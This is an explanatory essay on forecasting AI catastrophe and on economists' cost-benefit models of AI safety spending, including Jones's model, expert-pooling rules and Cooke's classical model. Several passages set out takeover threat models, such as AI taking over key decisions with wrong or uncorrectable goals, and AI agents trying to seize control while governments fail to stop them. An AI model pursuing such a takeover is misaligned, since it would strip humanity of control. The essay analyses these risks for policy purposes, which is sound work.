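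The next survey, which closed on 10 June 2026, asked about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both groups thought an AI-driven event would more likely than not cause major harm by 2050, even though the tournament's two groups had been furthest apart on AI. This doesn't show that they now agree about extinction, because people can all expect serious accidents and still differ widely about whether one could kill everybody.

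An early report of the panel's results said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI would compress years of research into days and write prize-winning novels. The question had asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose this scenario as the closest match to reality, which is a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of victory, and an expert who expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario might have been almost certain that it would not win a majority. The Institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

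Another dispute concerned the survey published in February 2026, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's summary made the superforecasters sound "bullish" when the full report was more qualified. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but decision-makers who rely on these surveys should still read the question's wording before quoting the number.

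### Remedies and rare disasters

The specialists did best at forecasting what AI systems would soon be able to do, which they predicted more accurately than superforecasters. These capabilities are only part of what determines the probability of a catastrophe, and that probability is only one component of a ranking. None of the scored questions tested how a dangerous system would behave, or whether a government would restrain its developer in time.

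The climate questions come closest to testing forecasts about remedies. Renewable hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide are both meant to reduce a danger, and both groups expected them to become cheaper or spread faster than they did. An economist or engineer estimating the cost of an AI safeguard could make the same mistake. But two technologies are too few to establish a general bias, and neither result measures how much the technology reduces the danger from climate change.

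That share is especially hard to score for AI. In the biosecurity survey, experts estimated how far safeguards on AI models and screening of genetic orders would cut the risk of an epidemic in 2028 if AI had become capable enough. If AI reaches that level, governments adopt both measures and no epidemic follows, researchers could score the forecast of an epidemic but not the forecast of what the measures achieved, because nobody will be able to see what would have happened without them.

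Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to test, because the absence of a disaster is weak evidence for one low estimate over another. The superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. If humanity survives AI until 2100, someone who trusted the two groups equally at the start should put a 50.7% probability on the superforecasters' figure being the right one, and 49.3% on the experts'.

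Forecasters could learn more by making many forecasts about smaller disasters. Suppose one group gives each of 100 unrelated dangers a 3% chance of happening, and the other gives each 0.38%. If 3% is right, the chance that none of them happens is about 5%. If 0.38% is right, it is about 68%. Seeing no disasters would therefore be fairly strong evidence for the lower figure, and seeing three would be strong evidence for the higher one. Such a test would show which group is better at judging small probabilities, but not whether that group could judge a danger unlike any of the hundred, which is what many AI specialists believe they are facing.

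A survey of economists and AI experts will test economists' own knowledge more fairly, because it includes forecasts of growth, employment and wealth for 2030. Whichever group proves more accurate will have a better claim to estimate AI's economic effects. No comparable result is due for the size of an AI catastrophe, and no such result could settle the weights.

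## What cost-benefit calculations of AI catastrophe depend on

Economists have to estimate the value of AI safety before anyone has tested the accuracy of forecasts of catastrophe. They take a probability from another source, multiply it by the value of the lives at stake, and consider how much spending could reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does this for the United States and concludes that the country should probably spend at least 1% of its GDP each year on reducing the risk.

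Jones is a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, whose author is a friend of his, Jones's two papers on AI risk came before he went on leave to work at Anthropic. The job is therefore no reason to discount them. One idea he raises, a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, would cost companies like Anthropic money.

### From one life to a national budget

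US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million a life, well below the $10 million figure.

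Jones applies the same arithmetic to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $86,000. If the risk is spread over two decades, removing it is worth about 5% of GDP a year.

That is a long extrapolation, because a 1% risk is a thousand times larger than one in 100,000. Many people who would pay $100 for a safer car could not afford $100,000 to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Jones's second benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier's (2025) comment on Jones's paper, adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects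 everyone else too, so it has a reason to hope that others will pay.

### The model

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. No programme is likely to do that, so Jones built a model in which spending removes part of it. People divide their income between consumption and safety, and extinction either happens once, at the end of a decade, or doesn't happen. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. That condition gives the equation:

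**s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v**

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety and δ is the risk of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is measured in years of average consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so if a life is valued at $10 million, v is about 180. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, which Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, and s is about the same.

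Effectiveness changes as spending rises, because the cheapest precautions come first. Jones assumes that the risk follows this curve:

**risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]**

Jones sets the risk without any spending, δ₀, at 1%, and the share of it that spending could ever remove, φ, at one half. The parameter α determines how quickly spending, x, reduces the risk. Jones chooses α so that spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. The first year's worth of GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the next cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount gets it below 0.5%.

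### The published results

With these values, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
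| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective precautions don't always justify more spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best level of spending is lower than in the baseline, because a smaller amount is enough to remove most of that risk. The best level is also lower if a year's GDP would remove only 20%, because the spending then removes too little risk.

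Other writers give different figures for the baseline. The investment writer Klement puts it at 15.3%, which looks like a slip. His other figures match the paper, and both the January and March 2025 drafts have 15.8%. In a lecture on the economics of extinction, Andrew Leigh says that the figure in Jones's "baseline selfish calibration" is above 8%. Leigh's figure is really the average of 10 million simulations, in which Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random from ranges centred on or near the baseline values. It was 8.1%, and Jones's table gives it under the heading "Selfish baseline", so the confusion is easy to understand. (Selfish means that future generations count for nothing.)

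The average best level of spending across the simulations is lower than the baseline because changing an input in one direction lowers spending by more than an equal change in the other direction raises it. For example, taking half a percentage point off the initial risk lowers the best level of spending by 7.5 points, while adding half a point raises it by only about four. The best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and nothing in 33.1%, usually because the risk was low and the precautions worked poorly.

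### A check against the $100,000

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's initial arithmetic. Spread over ten years, $100,000 is $10,000 a year, or about 12% of GDP per person, and nobody should pay more than that to remove the whole 1% risk. Yet the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP, which removes only a third of the risk. Over the decade, each person would pay about $136,000 for a reduction worth about $33,000.

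The trouble seems to be that Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates the reduction in risk, but only one year when he calculates the cost. If the model included the cost of all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero. Spending a year's GDP costs $86,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. The first few dollars bring more benefit per dollar, but still less than they cost. Neither Chevalier nor the other economist whose comments on the paper are public mentions this, and a different reading of the model might justify the calculation. But the gap between $136,000 and $33,000 doesn't depend on any subtle point of theory.

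The correction changes which probabilities justify spending. In the published model, with the other baseline values unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero if the initial risk is below about 0.24%. If people pay for all ten years, that threshold rises to about 2.4%. In the tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2050 was 0.03% among superforecasters and 1.1% among AI experts. Only the experts' median is above the first threshold, and both are below the second. At 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, the best amount in the corrected model is still about 8% of GDP a year. These comparisons are rough because the forecasts cover different periods and the survey's 5% includes outcomes other than extinction.

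In slides from August 2025, Jones also makes a more modest suggestion, that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. This can be checked without the model. At $10 million per life, $100 billion is the value of 10,000 lives, or about 0.003% of the US population. A year of such spending is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.997%. If lives outside the United States were counted, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

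On Jones's baseline curve, spending $100 billion would lower the risk by about 0.001 percentage points, which is too little to justify the spending if only American lives count. But he had no evidence for the curve. A specialist who could show that the money would reduce the risk three times as much would have settled the question, at least for anyone who accepts valuing a life at $10 million.

### Which inputs are economics

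| Input | Baseline value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a life | $10 million | US agencies, using economists' studies of what people pay for safety |
| How quickly extra consumption loses its appeal | A coefficient of 2 | Economics |
| Discount rate | 1% a year | Jones's choice, within the usual methods of economics |
| Risk of extinction | 1% | Borrowed: Jones cites AI researchers' estimates and picks a lower figure |
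| Time until the danger | 10 years | Jones's judgement, given recent progress in AI |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | Half | Assumed |
| Share of that removed by a year's GDP | Half | Assumed |
| Weight on future generations | None | A moral choice |

Economists have special knowledge of the first three inputs. Jones takes the risk estimate from AI specialists but gives no source for the two effectiveness figures, and it isn't clear who could have supplied them. An AI engineer may know which safeguards work on today's models, but hardly anyone has thought about what a programme costing trillions of dollars would do.

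In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari praises Jones for taking on the question but doubts the risk estimate Jones took from a survey of technical specialists, because people tend to give probabilities for rare events that are too close to the middle of the scale, and their answers vary with the wording. He also quotes a prominent technical specialist, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the leading American association for AI research, who thinks the survey's questions reflect an "AI-doomer" outlook.

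Lashkari's more basic doubt about the spending is that Jones treats the country's future income as fixed whatever it spends on safety. That assumption makes sense for a research grant, but most proposals for making AI safer also affect how quickly companies develop it. A law that delayed powerful AI by five years might cost the government almost nothing but postpone a great deal of growth, and the model doesn't account for that delay.

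Jones's main calculation gives future generations no weight, which avoids a dispute that economists can't settle. He also considers a case in which people care about one future generation that is as large as today's population and whose members have twice as much life ahead of them as the average living American. This roughly triples the value of survival and raises the optimal level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Someone who counts trillions of possible descendants would value survival far more. Others think that people who never come into existence lose nothing, so they can accept Jones's weight of zero.

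### What countries pay to stop asteroids

If Jones is right about the value of a life, governments should also be spending heavily on other extinction threats. Chevalier looked at asteroids to see whether they do. The United States spent at most $3 billion on a programme that included successfully knocking a harmless asteroid off its path in 2022. Chevalier estimates that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. For 340 million Americans, that averts about 4,000 expected deaths, at a cost of about $750,000 each. Jones's comparable figure for a life ten years from now is $7.5 million.

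Chevalier treats the $750,000 as a guide to what the country is willing to pay, and suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. But NASA's programme may have cost less than the country would have paid. The same may be true of airbags, which cost only $1.2 million for each life they save, and nobody infers from this that Americans value a life at $1.2 million. Chevalier's inference holds only if NASA could have bought ten times as much safety for ten times the money, which she assumes in her calculation.

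Her evidence on other countries is harder to dismiss. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. A country that held back on AI might also lose business to one that didn't. Jones calculates what a single decision-maker acting for everyone should do, but no such decision-maker exists.

### Growth against extinction

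In an earlier paper, from 2024, Jones considers whether to develop advanced AI at all. In his scenario, it would raise growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. How large a risk people should accept depends almost entirely on how much they would enjoy being far richer.

Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. On that assumption, Jones finds that people should accept a 33% chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead levels off as income rises, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. In the version he uses in his 2025 paper, a single doubling of consumption provides half of all the extra wellbeing that consumption could ever provide. After that, Jones argues, staying alive to enjoy what people already have matters more than consuming more.

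The answer changes again if AI cures diseases. If it halved death rates, people whose wellbeing levels off should accept a 25% risk of extinction, because they care only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI. An AI specialist might know whether the cures are plausible, but the jump from 2% to 33% comes only from changing an assumption about human preferences.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, favour the assumption that wellbeing levels off and reach a more cautious conclusion. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology. They think the world is investing far too little in AI safety.

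One cost-benefit calculation splits the probability of doom into four parts: the probability that AI becomes able to do all human work (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that its goals are right at first but it cannot correct them when circumstances change (p₄).

**p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

If each of the four parts has a probability of 50%, the total probability of catastrophe is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. If the AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of having the wrong goals and a 50% chance of being unable to correct them, the total is again about 20%. The two cases call for different remedies, because only the first leaves a good chance that the AI never arrives. Growiec and Prettner know of no experts who have estimated the four parts, and they acknowledge making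 up the numbers to match well-known people's totals.

Their conclusion also rests on the claim that growth can explode only if AI takes over the big decisions, because slow human managers and officials would otherwise hold everything up. The riches and the danger would then arrive together. If the economy could grow, say, three times as fast as now with people still in control, there would be much less reason to gamble. Nobody has the evidence to settle whether that is possible, and settling it would take both an economist's knowledge of bottlenecks and an engineer's knowledge of what AI can safely do without supervision.

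### Leigh and Acemoglu

Leigh puts extinction first for a different reason. In the May 2026 lecture, available as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he argues that markets reward companies for making technology more powerful but give them little reason to make it safe. A company keeps most of the profit from a better model, but the benefit of a safeguard goes largely to its rivals, foreigners and people not yet born. Politicians also have weak incentives to prevent disasters, because voters never see the ones that were prevented.

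This argument belongs to economics, and it holds at almost any probability of catastrophe. It shows that countries will spend less than they should, but not how much they should spend. Leigh's choice of priorities comes from outside economics. He names AI and engineered pandemics as the two gravest threats because the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 17% risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points and engineered pandemics for about 3. Leigh's economic argument would apply equally well if Ord had reversed the two figures.

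Growiec and Prettner cite Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, as expecting AI to bring a small to moderate rise in growth. They place his view in the branch of their diagram where AI that can do all human work never arrives, so there is neither AI doom nor great wealth. An economist who expects that outcome will sensibly put jobs, wages and the power of large companies ahead of extinction. Lashkari raises similar concerns when he asks whether mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power should count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

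Acemoglu has considered larger dangers too. Jones notes that Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if the harm it might do is irreversible. So Acemoglu and Jones may agree about how to weigh costs and benefits. They differ mainly about what AI will be able to do, and being an economist doesn't give either of them authority on that question.

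### Whether the probabilities are fit to use

Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities because they see no validated method for estimating them, so they would reject all these calculations, which take such a probability as their first input. Chevalier can cite a one in 700,000 chance per year of an asteroid impact that might end civilisation, because astronomers know how objects move through space and roughly how many there are. The 1% in Jones's model has no comparable evidence to support it.

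Jones's simulations partly address this problem by using a range of risks from 0 to 2% instead of a single figure. But someone still has to guess the limits of that range, and the result depends on their choice. When Jones raised the upper limit to 10%, the average level of spending rose from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%.

A better reply is to reverse the calculation by working out how much a programme would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost, as with the 0.003 percentage points for $100 billion, and then asking whether a reduction of that size is believable. This doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, though the total can't be smaller than the reduction. A finance minister who refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to fund the programme. Those who would spend nothing are also making a judgement about the reduction, because they must think that the programme would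 achieve less than the required amount.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still largely holds for policies that restrict people, because a government owes those people reasons. A grant for safety research limits nobody's freedom much, so a funder can reasonably make it on weak evidence, as funders do in other sciences. A ban on training large models is more restrictive and needs stronger evidence. If Lashkari is right that most serious safety proposals affect the development of AI, many of them will need better support than a break-even calculation.

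### Losses without a limit

Some economists have argued that a precise probability hardly matters if the possible loss is large enough. The best-known version of this idea is Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", from his 2009 work on climate change, which Leigh mentions in his lecture. The theorem concerns risks with fat tails, where the chance of a disaster shrinks slowly as the disaster gets worse.

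Suppose that each time the size of a loss doubles, its probability halves. A loss of 2 has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 4 a probability of 1/4, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, and because there is no largest loss, the total is infinite. If each doubling instead cut the probability to a quarter, the contributions would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total would be 1. Weitzman showed that when people are unsure how the climate works, their expected loss may be infinite, as in the first case. In principle, they should then give up almost anything to make the future a little safer.

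William Nordhaus, among others, objected that the theorem needs fat tails and also a strong assumption about preferences, that a person's wellbeing falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Such a person would give up nearly everything to avoid even the smallest chance of ruin, but real people accept a small risk of death when they cross the road to buy a newspaper.

Leigh is right that Jones's result points in the same direction as the theorem but does not rely on it. The worst outcome in Jones's model is that everyone dies. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, but a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them is an expected loss of only $3.4 million, so the probability still matters a great deal.

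Infinite losses can't be used to compare dangers. If an AI catastrophe and an engineered pandemic both have an infinite expected cost, the calculation gives no reason to spend the next dollar on one rather than the other. Valuing all future lives equally creates the same problem. Growiec and Prettner point out that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so any chance of securing it outweighs any finite benefit. Discounting avoids this, but it makes later lives count for much less than earlier ones. Leigh observes that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than those of all eight billion people alive today.

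### Choosing without probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that when officials cannot assign probabilities at all, it can sometimes be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But he wants them to use this rule only when the worst outcome is grave and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. Otherwise the rule would forbid almost everything, since nearly any action could conceivably end in disaster.

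Applied literally, the rule doesn't help much with AI safety spending. In Jones's model, half the risk remains however much the country spends, so the worst outcome is extinction whether it spends 15% of GDP or nothing. The rule would therefore favor spending nothing.

Lashkari suggests a version that avoids this problem. Decision-makers start with a range of probabilities they can't rule out and choose the action that does best if the most pessimistic one is true. In practice, they do the ordinary calculation with the highest figure in the range, so if the range ran from 0 to 2%, they would use 2%.

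A planner must still decide whose estimates belong in the range. Those that Growiec and Prettner compiled from well-known people run from below 0.01% to above 95%. If the planner included them all, they would have to act as if doom were almost certain because of the highest estimate. Leaving some out would require a reason to trust the others more, which economics doesn't supply.

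## How to combine the two groups' judgments

A planner who has no reason to trust either group more can combine their estimates in several ways, and the choice of method can change the decision. Suppose a funder wants to save as many lives as possible on average and has to choose between two programmes that cost the same. One would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, in a world of 8 billion people. The other is certain to save 10 million lives.

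For the risk, the funder turns to the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster said 0.38%. At 3%, the AI programme saves 3% × 10% × 8 billion = 24 million expected lives. At 0.38%, it saves about 3 million. The two programmes are equally good when

**probability × 10% × 8 billion = 10 million**

The break-even probability is therefore 10 million ÷ 800 million, or 1.25%. The AI experts' figure is higher and the superforecasters' is lower, so the funder's choice depends on how it combines the two.

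At least both groups were estimating the same event. The funder couldn't add the Delphi figures from Saeri and colleagues to the average, because an event can count as a catastrophe on their scale even if nobody dies.

### Two kinds of average

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, the pooled probability is (3% + 0.38%) ÷ 2 = 1.69%. At that probability, the AI programme saves 13.5 million lives in expectation and ranks above the alternative.

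The other common rule averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 3% becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.97 = 0.0309, and 0.38% becomes 0.0038. For two forecasts with equal weights, averaging the logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

**pooled odds = √(0.0309 × 0.0038) ≈ 0.0109**

This converts back to a probability of 1.07%. The AI programme now saves 8.6 million expected lives and ranks below its rival. The forecasts have not changed, so the pooling rule alone has reversed the order.

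The two rules treat very low forecasts differently. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, linear pooling with equal weights would still give 1.5%, and the AI programme would still win with 12 million lives. Even a forecast of zero would not change that, so the AI experts' 3% is enough to decide the result. Log-odds averaging has the opposite weakness. A forecast of one in a million would cut the programme's benefit to about 140,000 lives, and a forecast of zero would cut it to nothing, whatever the AI experts said.

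### When each average makes sense

Linear pooling suits a funder who thinks one group is right about AI and the other is wrong, but can't tell which. If each group is equally likely to be right, the probability of extinction is half of 3% plus half of 0.38%. Calculating the lives saved under each group's view and averaging the two results gives the same 13.5 million.

Averaging log odds makes more sense when forecasters understand the risk in similar ways and have similar evidence, but make individual errors. If one estimate of a small probability is three times too high and another is three times too low, averaging their log odds almost cancels the errors, while averaging the probabilities gives a result that is too high.

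Averaging log odds has also been more accurate than averaging probabilities on ordinary questions. The statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues found this in 2014 when they compared pooling rules on about 1,300 people's answers to 69 geopolitical questions. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, averaged log odds had a Brier score of 0.130 and averaged probabilities had 0.138 (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122, a gain about twice as large as the difference between the two formulas.

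This record is little help in judging forecasts of extinction. If humanity survives, a forecast of 1.69% gets a Brier score of 0.0003 and a forecast of 1.07% gets 0.0001. That difference would be negligible in any average over hundreds of questions, but the funder would spend the money differently depending on which forecast it used.

The tournament's participants also argued for four months without converging, and the later project with 22 people traced much of the disagreement to different starting assumptions about how the world changes. The two groups' forecasts therefore seem to reflect rival views of how the world works more than noisy estimates from the same evidence. That favours linear pooling here, which in turn favours the AI programme.

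When the two groups hold rival pictures of a risk, it is safest to calculate the quantity the funder cares about under each picture and then average the results. Averaging the probabilities first can give the wrong answer if that quantity isn't proportional to the probability. Suppose one group puts the risk of extinction at 1% a year and the other at 0.1%. Humanity can expect to last 100 years on the first estimate and 1,000 on the second, an average of 550. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.55% a year, which implies only about 180 years.

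### Equal weights for whom?

Equal weighting is simple, and a funder who uses it doesn't have to judge who forecasts better. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that any other weights are themselves uncertain. The tournament gives some support to equal weights, since the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, although the AI experts did better on the four questions about AI.

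The funder still has to decide whether to give equal weight to each group or to each person. The tournament had 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. If each person had given their group's median and counted equally, linear pooling would produce 1.03% instead of 1.69%, and the rival would win. Another 15 AI experts with the same estimate would have been enough to put the AI programme ahead again. An organiser who recruits more of one group can therefore change the result without anyone noticing that recruitment has set the weights.

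With linear pooling, the AI programme wins if the AI experts get at least 33% of the weight. With log-odds averaging, they need at least 57%. The choice of pooling rule matters only if the funder gives them between 33% and 57%.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each question, experts give three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across all the questions.

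The calibration score measures how well the results match those shares. It starts from this statistic:

**T = 2N × sum of [s × ln(s ÷ p)] over the four bins**

N is the number of questions, p is the share of answers that a bin should contain, and s is the share it actually contains. T is zero when s equals p in every bin. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, so scores closer to one are better.

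An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, which is why Cooke added a score for informativeness:

**information = sum of [p × ln(p ÷ r)] over the four bins**

Here r is the width of a bin as a share of the whole range under consideration. The analyst averages the information score over the questions, and narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, but anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions. The combined forecast is a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

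Two invented experts, Ada and Ben, answer 20 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Ada usually gives a 90% range of 20 to 80, and Ben gives 40 to 60, both with 50 in the middle.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| T | 0.89 | 12.4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 96% | 4% |

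Ben's answers are five times as informative as Ada's, but 8 of the 20 true values fell outside his ranges, when only 2 should have. His calibration score is so low that his greater precision doesn't make up for it. If the AI experts were given Ada's weight and the superforecasters Ben's, the pooled risk of extinction would be 2.9%, and the AI programme would save about 23 million expected lives. With the weights swapped, it would save fewer than 4 million.

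### Evidence for and against performance weights

Cooke and his colleague Goossens tested the scores on teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers did significantly better on both scores when the questions were technical, as they should if the scores detect expertise. Cooke and Goossens also found support for performance weights over equal weights. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two weaknesses in the comparisons. The same formula, calibration multiplied by information, was used to set the weights and to judge the results, and so were the same questions.

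Abigail Colson and Cooke addressed the second weakness in 2017 by using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the results. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, though the scoring still used Cooke's own formula. The gain came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat worse calibrated on new questions.

Other critics object to the calibration score because it is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, experts get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The weights are also sensitive to the choice of test questions.

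Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, raises another objection that applies directly to AI. The calibration score assumes that the test questions are independent. If they all depend on a common cause, such as the price of oil, one surprise can push every answer into the same bin and make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

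In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 test questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If a similar correction reduces Ada and Ben's 20 questions to 12, Ben's T falls to 7.5, his calibration score rises from 0.006 to 0.058, and his weight rises from 4% to about 24%, with no change in his answers. Calleo warns that conclusions about individual experts depend on how the analyst models the dependence between questions.

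Writing more questions on the same subject doesn't solve the problem. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones. This limit would badly affect questions about AI test scores, because those scores tend to rise together, as they did in the tournament.

### The shortage of test questions for AI

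The classical model works best where the past resembles what experts have to forecast. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones. Someone who understood the past changes probably knew something useful about future ones.

The main obstacle to using performance weights for unprecedented harms from AI is that there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. An analyst could use questions on test scores, cyberattacks or new regulations instead, but the funder would then have to assume that people who answer those well are also better at judging extinction. The tournament's results don't support that assumption, and a better scoring formula wouldn't remove the need for it.

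Performance weights are easier to defend for components with a record of past outcomes. An analyst could test economists on what past safety programmes cost compared with their budgets, and engineers on how often known safeguards failed in trials. The funder could then use the resulting weights for cost and for the share of the risk removed, and equal weights for the probability of extinction.

### Asking each group only for what it knows

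Averaging can also lose information that the groups hold separately. Suppose a catastrophe will happen if AI agents try to seize control and governments fail to stop them. AI specialists have learned that the agents will try, but think governments have an even chance of stopping them. Political scientists have learned that governments will fail, but give even odds on whether the agents will try. Both groups put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, so any average of their estimates is also 50%, even though their combined knowledge shows that the catastrophe will happen.

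The funder would have discovered this by asking each group about its own subject. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI specialists give a 10% chance that AI systems will make a serious attempt to seize control by 2100. Political scientists give a 25% chance that companies and governments would fail to stop such an attempt, and experts in biology and weapons give a 40% chance that everyone would die as a result. The product is 1%, so the AI programme saves 8 million lives, fewer than the other programme. If the political scientists said 35%, the product would be 1.4%, and the AI programme would save 11.2 million, more than the other programme. The dispute would then be about how well governments respond to emergencies, which political scientists are much better placed to judge than the chance of human extinction.

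Each group has to assume, when making its estimate, that the earlier steps have happened. Political scientists who pictured today's chatbots, for example, would be judging the wrong attempt. As with Weinberg's reactors, the product of the groups' estimates leaves out any route to disaster that isn't on the list.

The order can also reverse when the probability of the risk and the share of it that a programme removes are linked. Suppose the programme removes only 5% of the risk if the AI experts are right about the danger, but 20% if the superforecasters are right. It then saves 12 million lives in the first case and 6 million in the second. The average is 9 million, which is fewer than the rival saves. Multiplying the average probability by the average share removed would give 16.9 million, and the funder would choose the programme instead. The funder should therefore ask for the probability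 and the share removed in each case before averaging.

### Expert estimates in models of AI risk

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind for less extreme harms. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses experts to turn AI systems' test scores into estimates of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a fuller procedure, in which researchers break a harm into parameters and attach a measure of AI ability to each. Experts then estimate each parameter's value at several levels of that ability, so when a new AI system scores higher, the researchers can look up the corresponding risk without convening another panel.

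The experts follow a version of the Delphi method called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They first estimate alone, giving a best guess and the lowest and highest values they find plausible. They then discuss the answers and make a second estimate alone. The researchers also run a simulated Delphi study with language models in place of people. The simulation is cheap, but models trained on much the same text are unlikely to give independent opinions, so a funder shouldn't count them as extra experts.

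Estimating the risk of even one harm takes a lot of work. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for models of AI-assisted attacks. One model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, had ten factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so each expert would have had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. To reduce the load, the researchers didn't ask about factors that already had a probability of at least 85%. Leaving out one such factor makes little difference, because AI could raise its probability by at most 18%. But if three such factors all rose from 85% to 100%, the total risk would rise by 63%.

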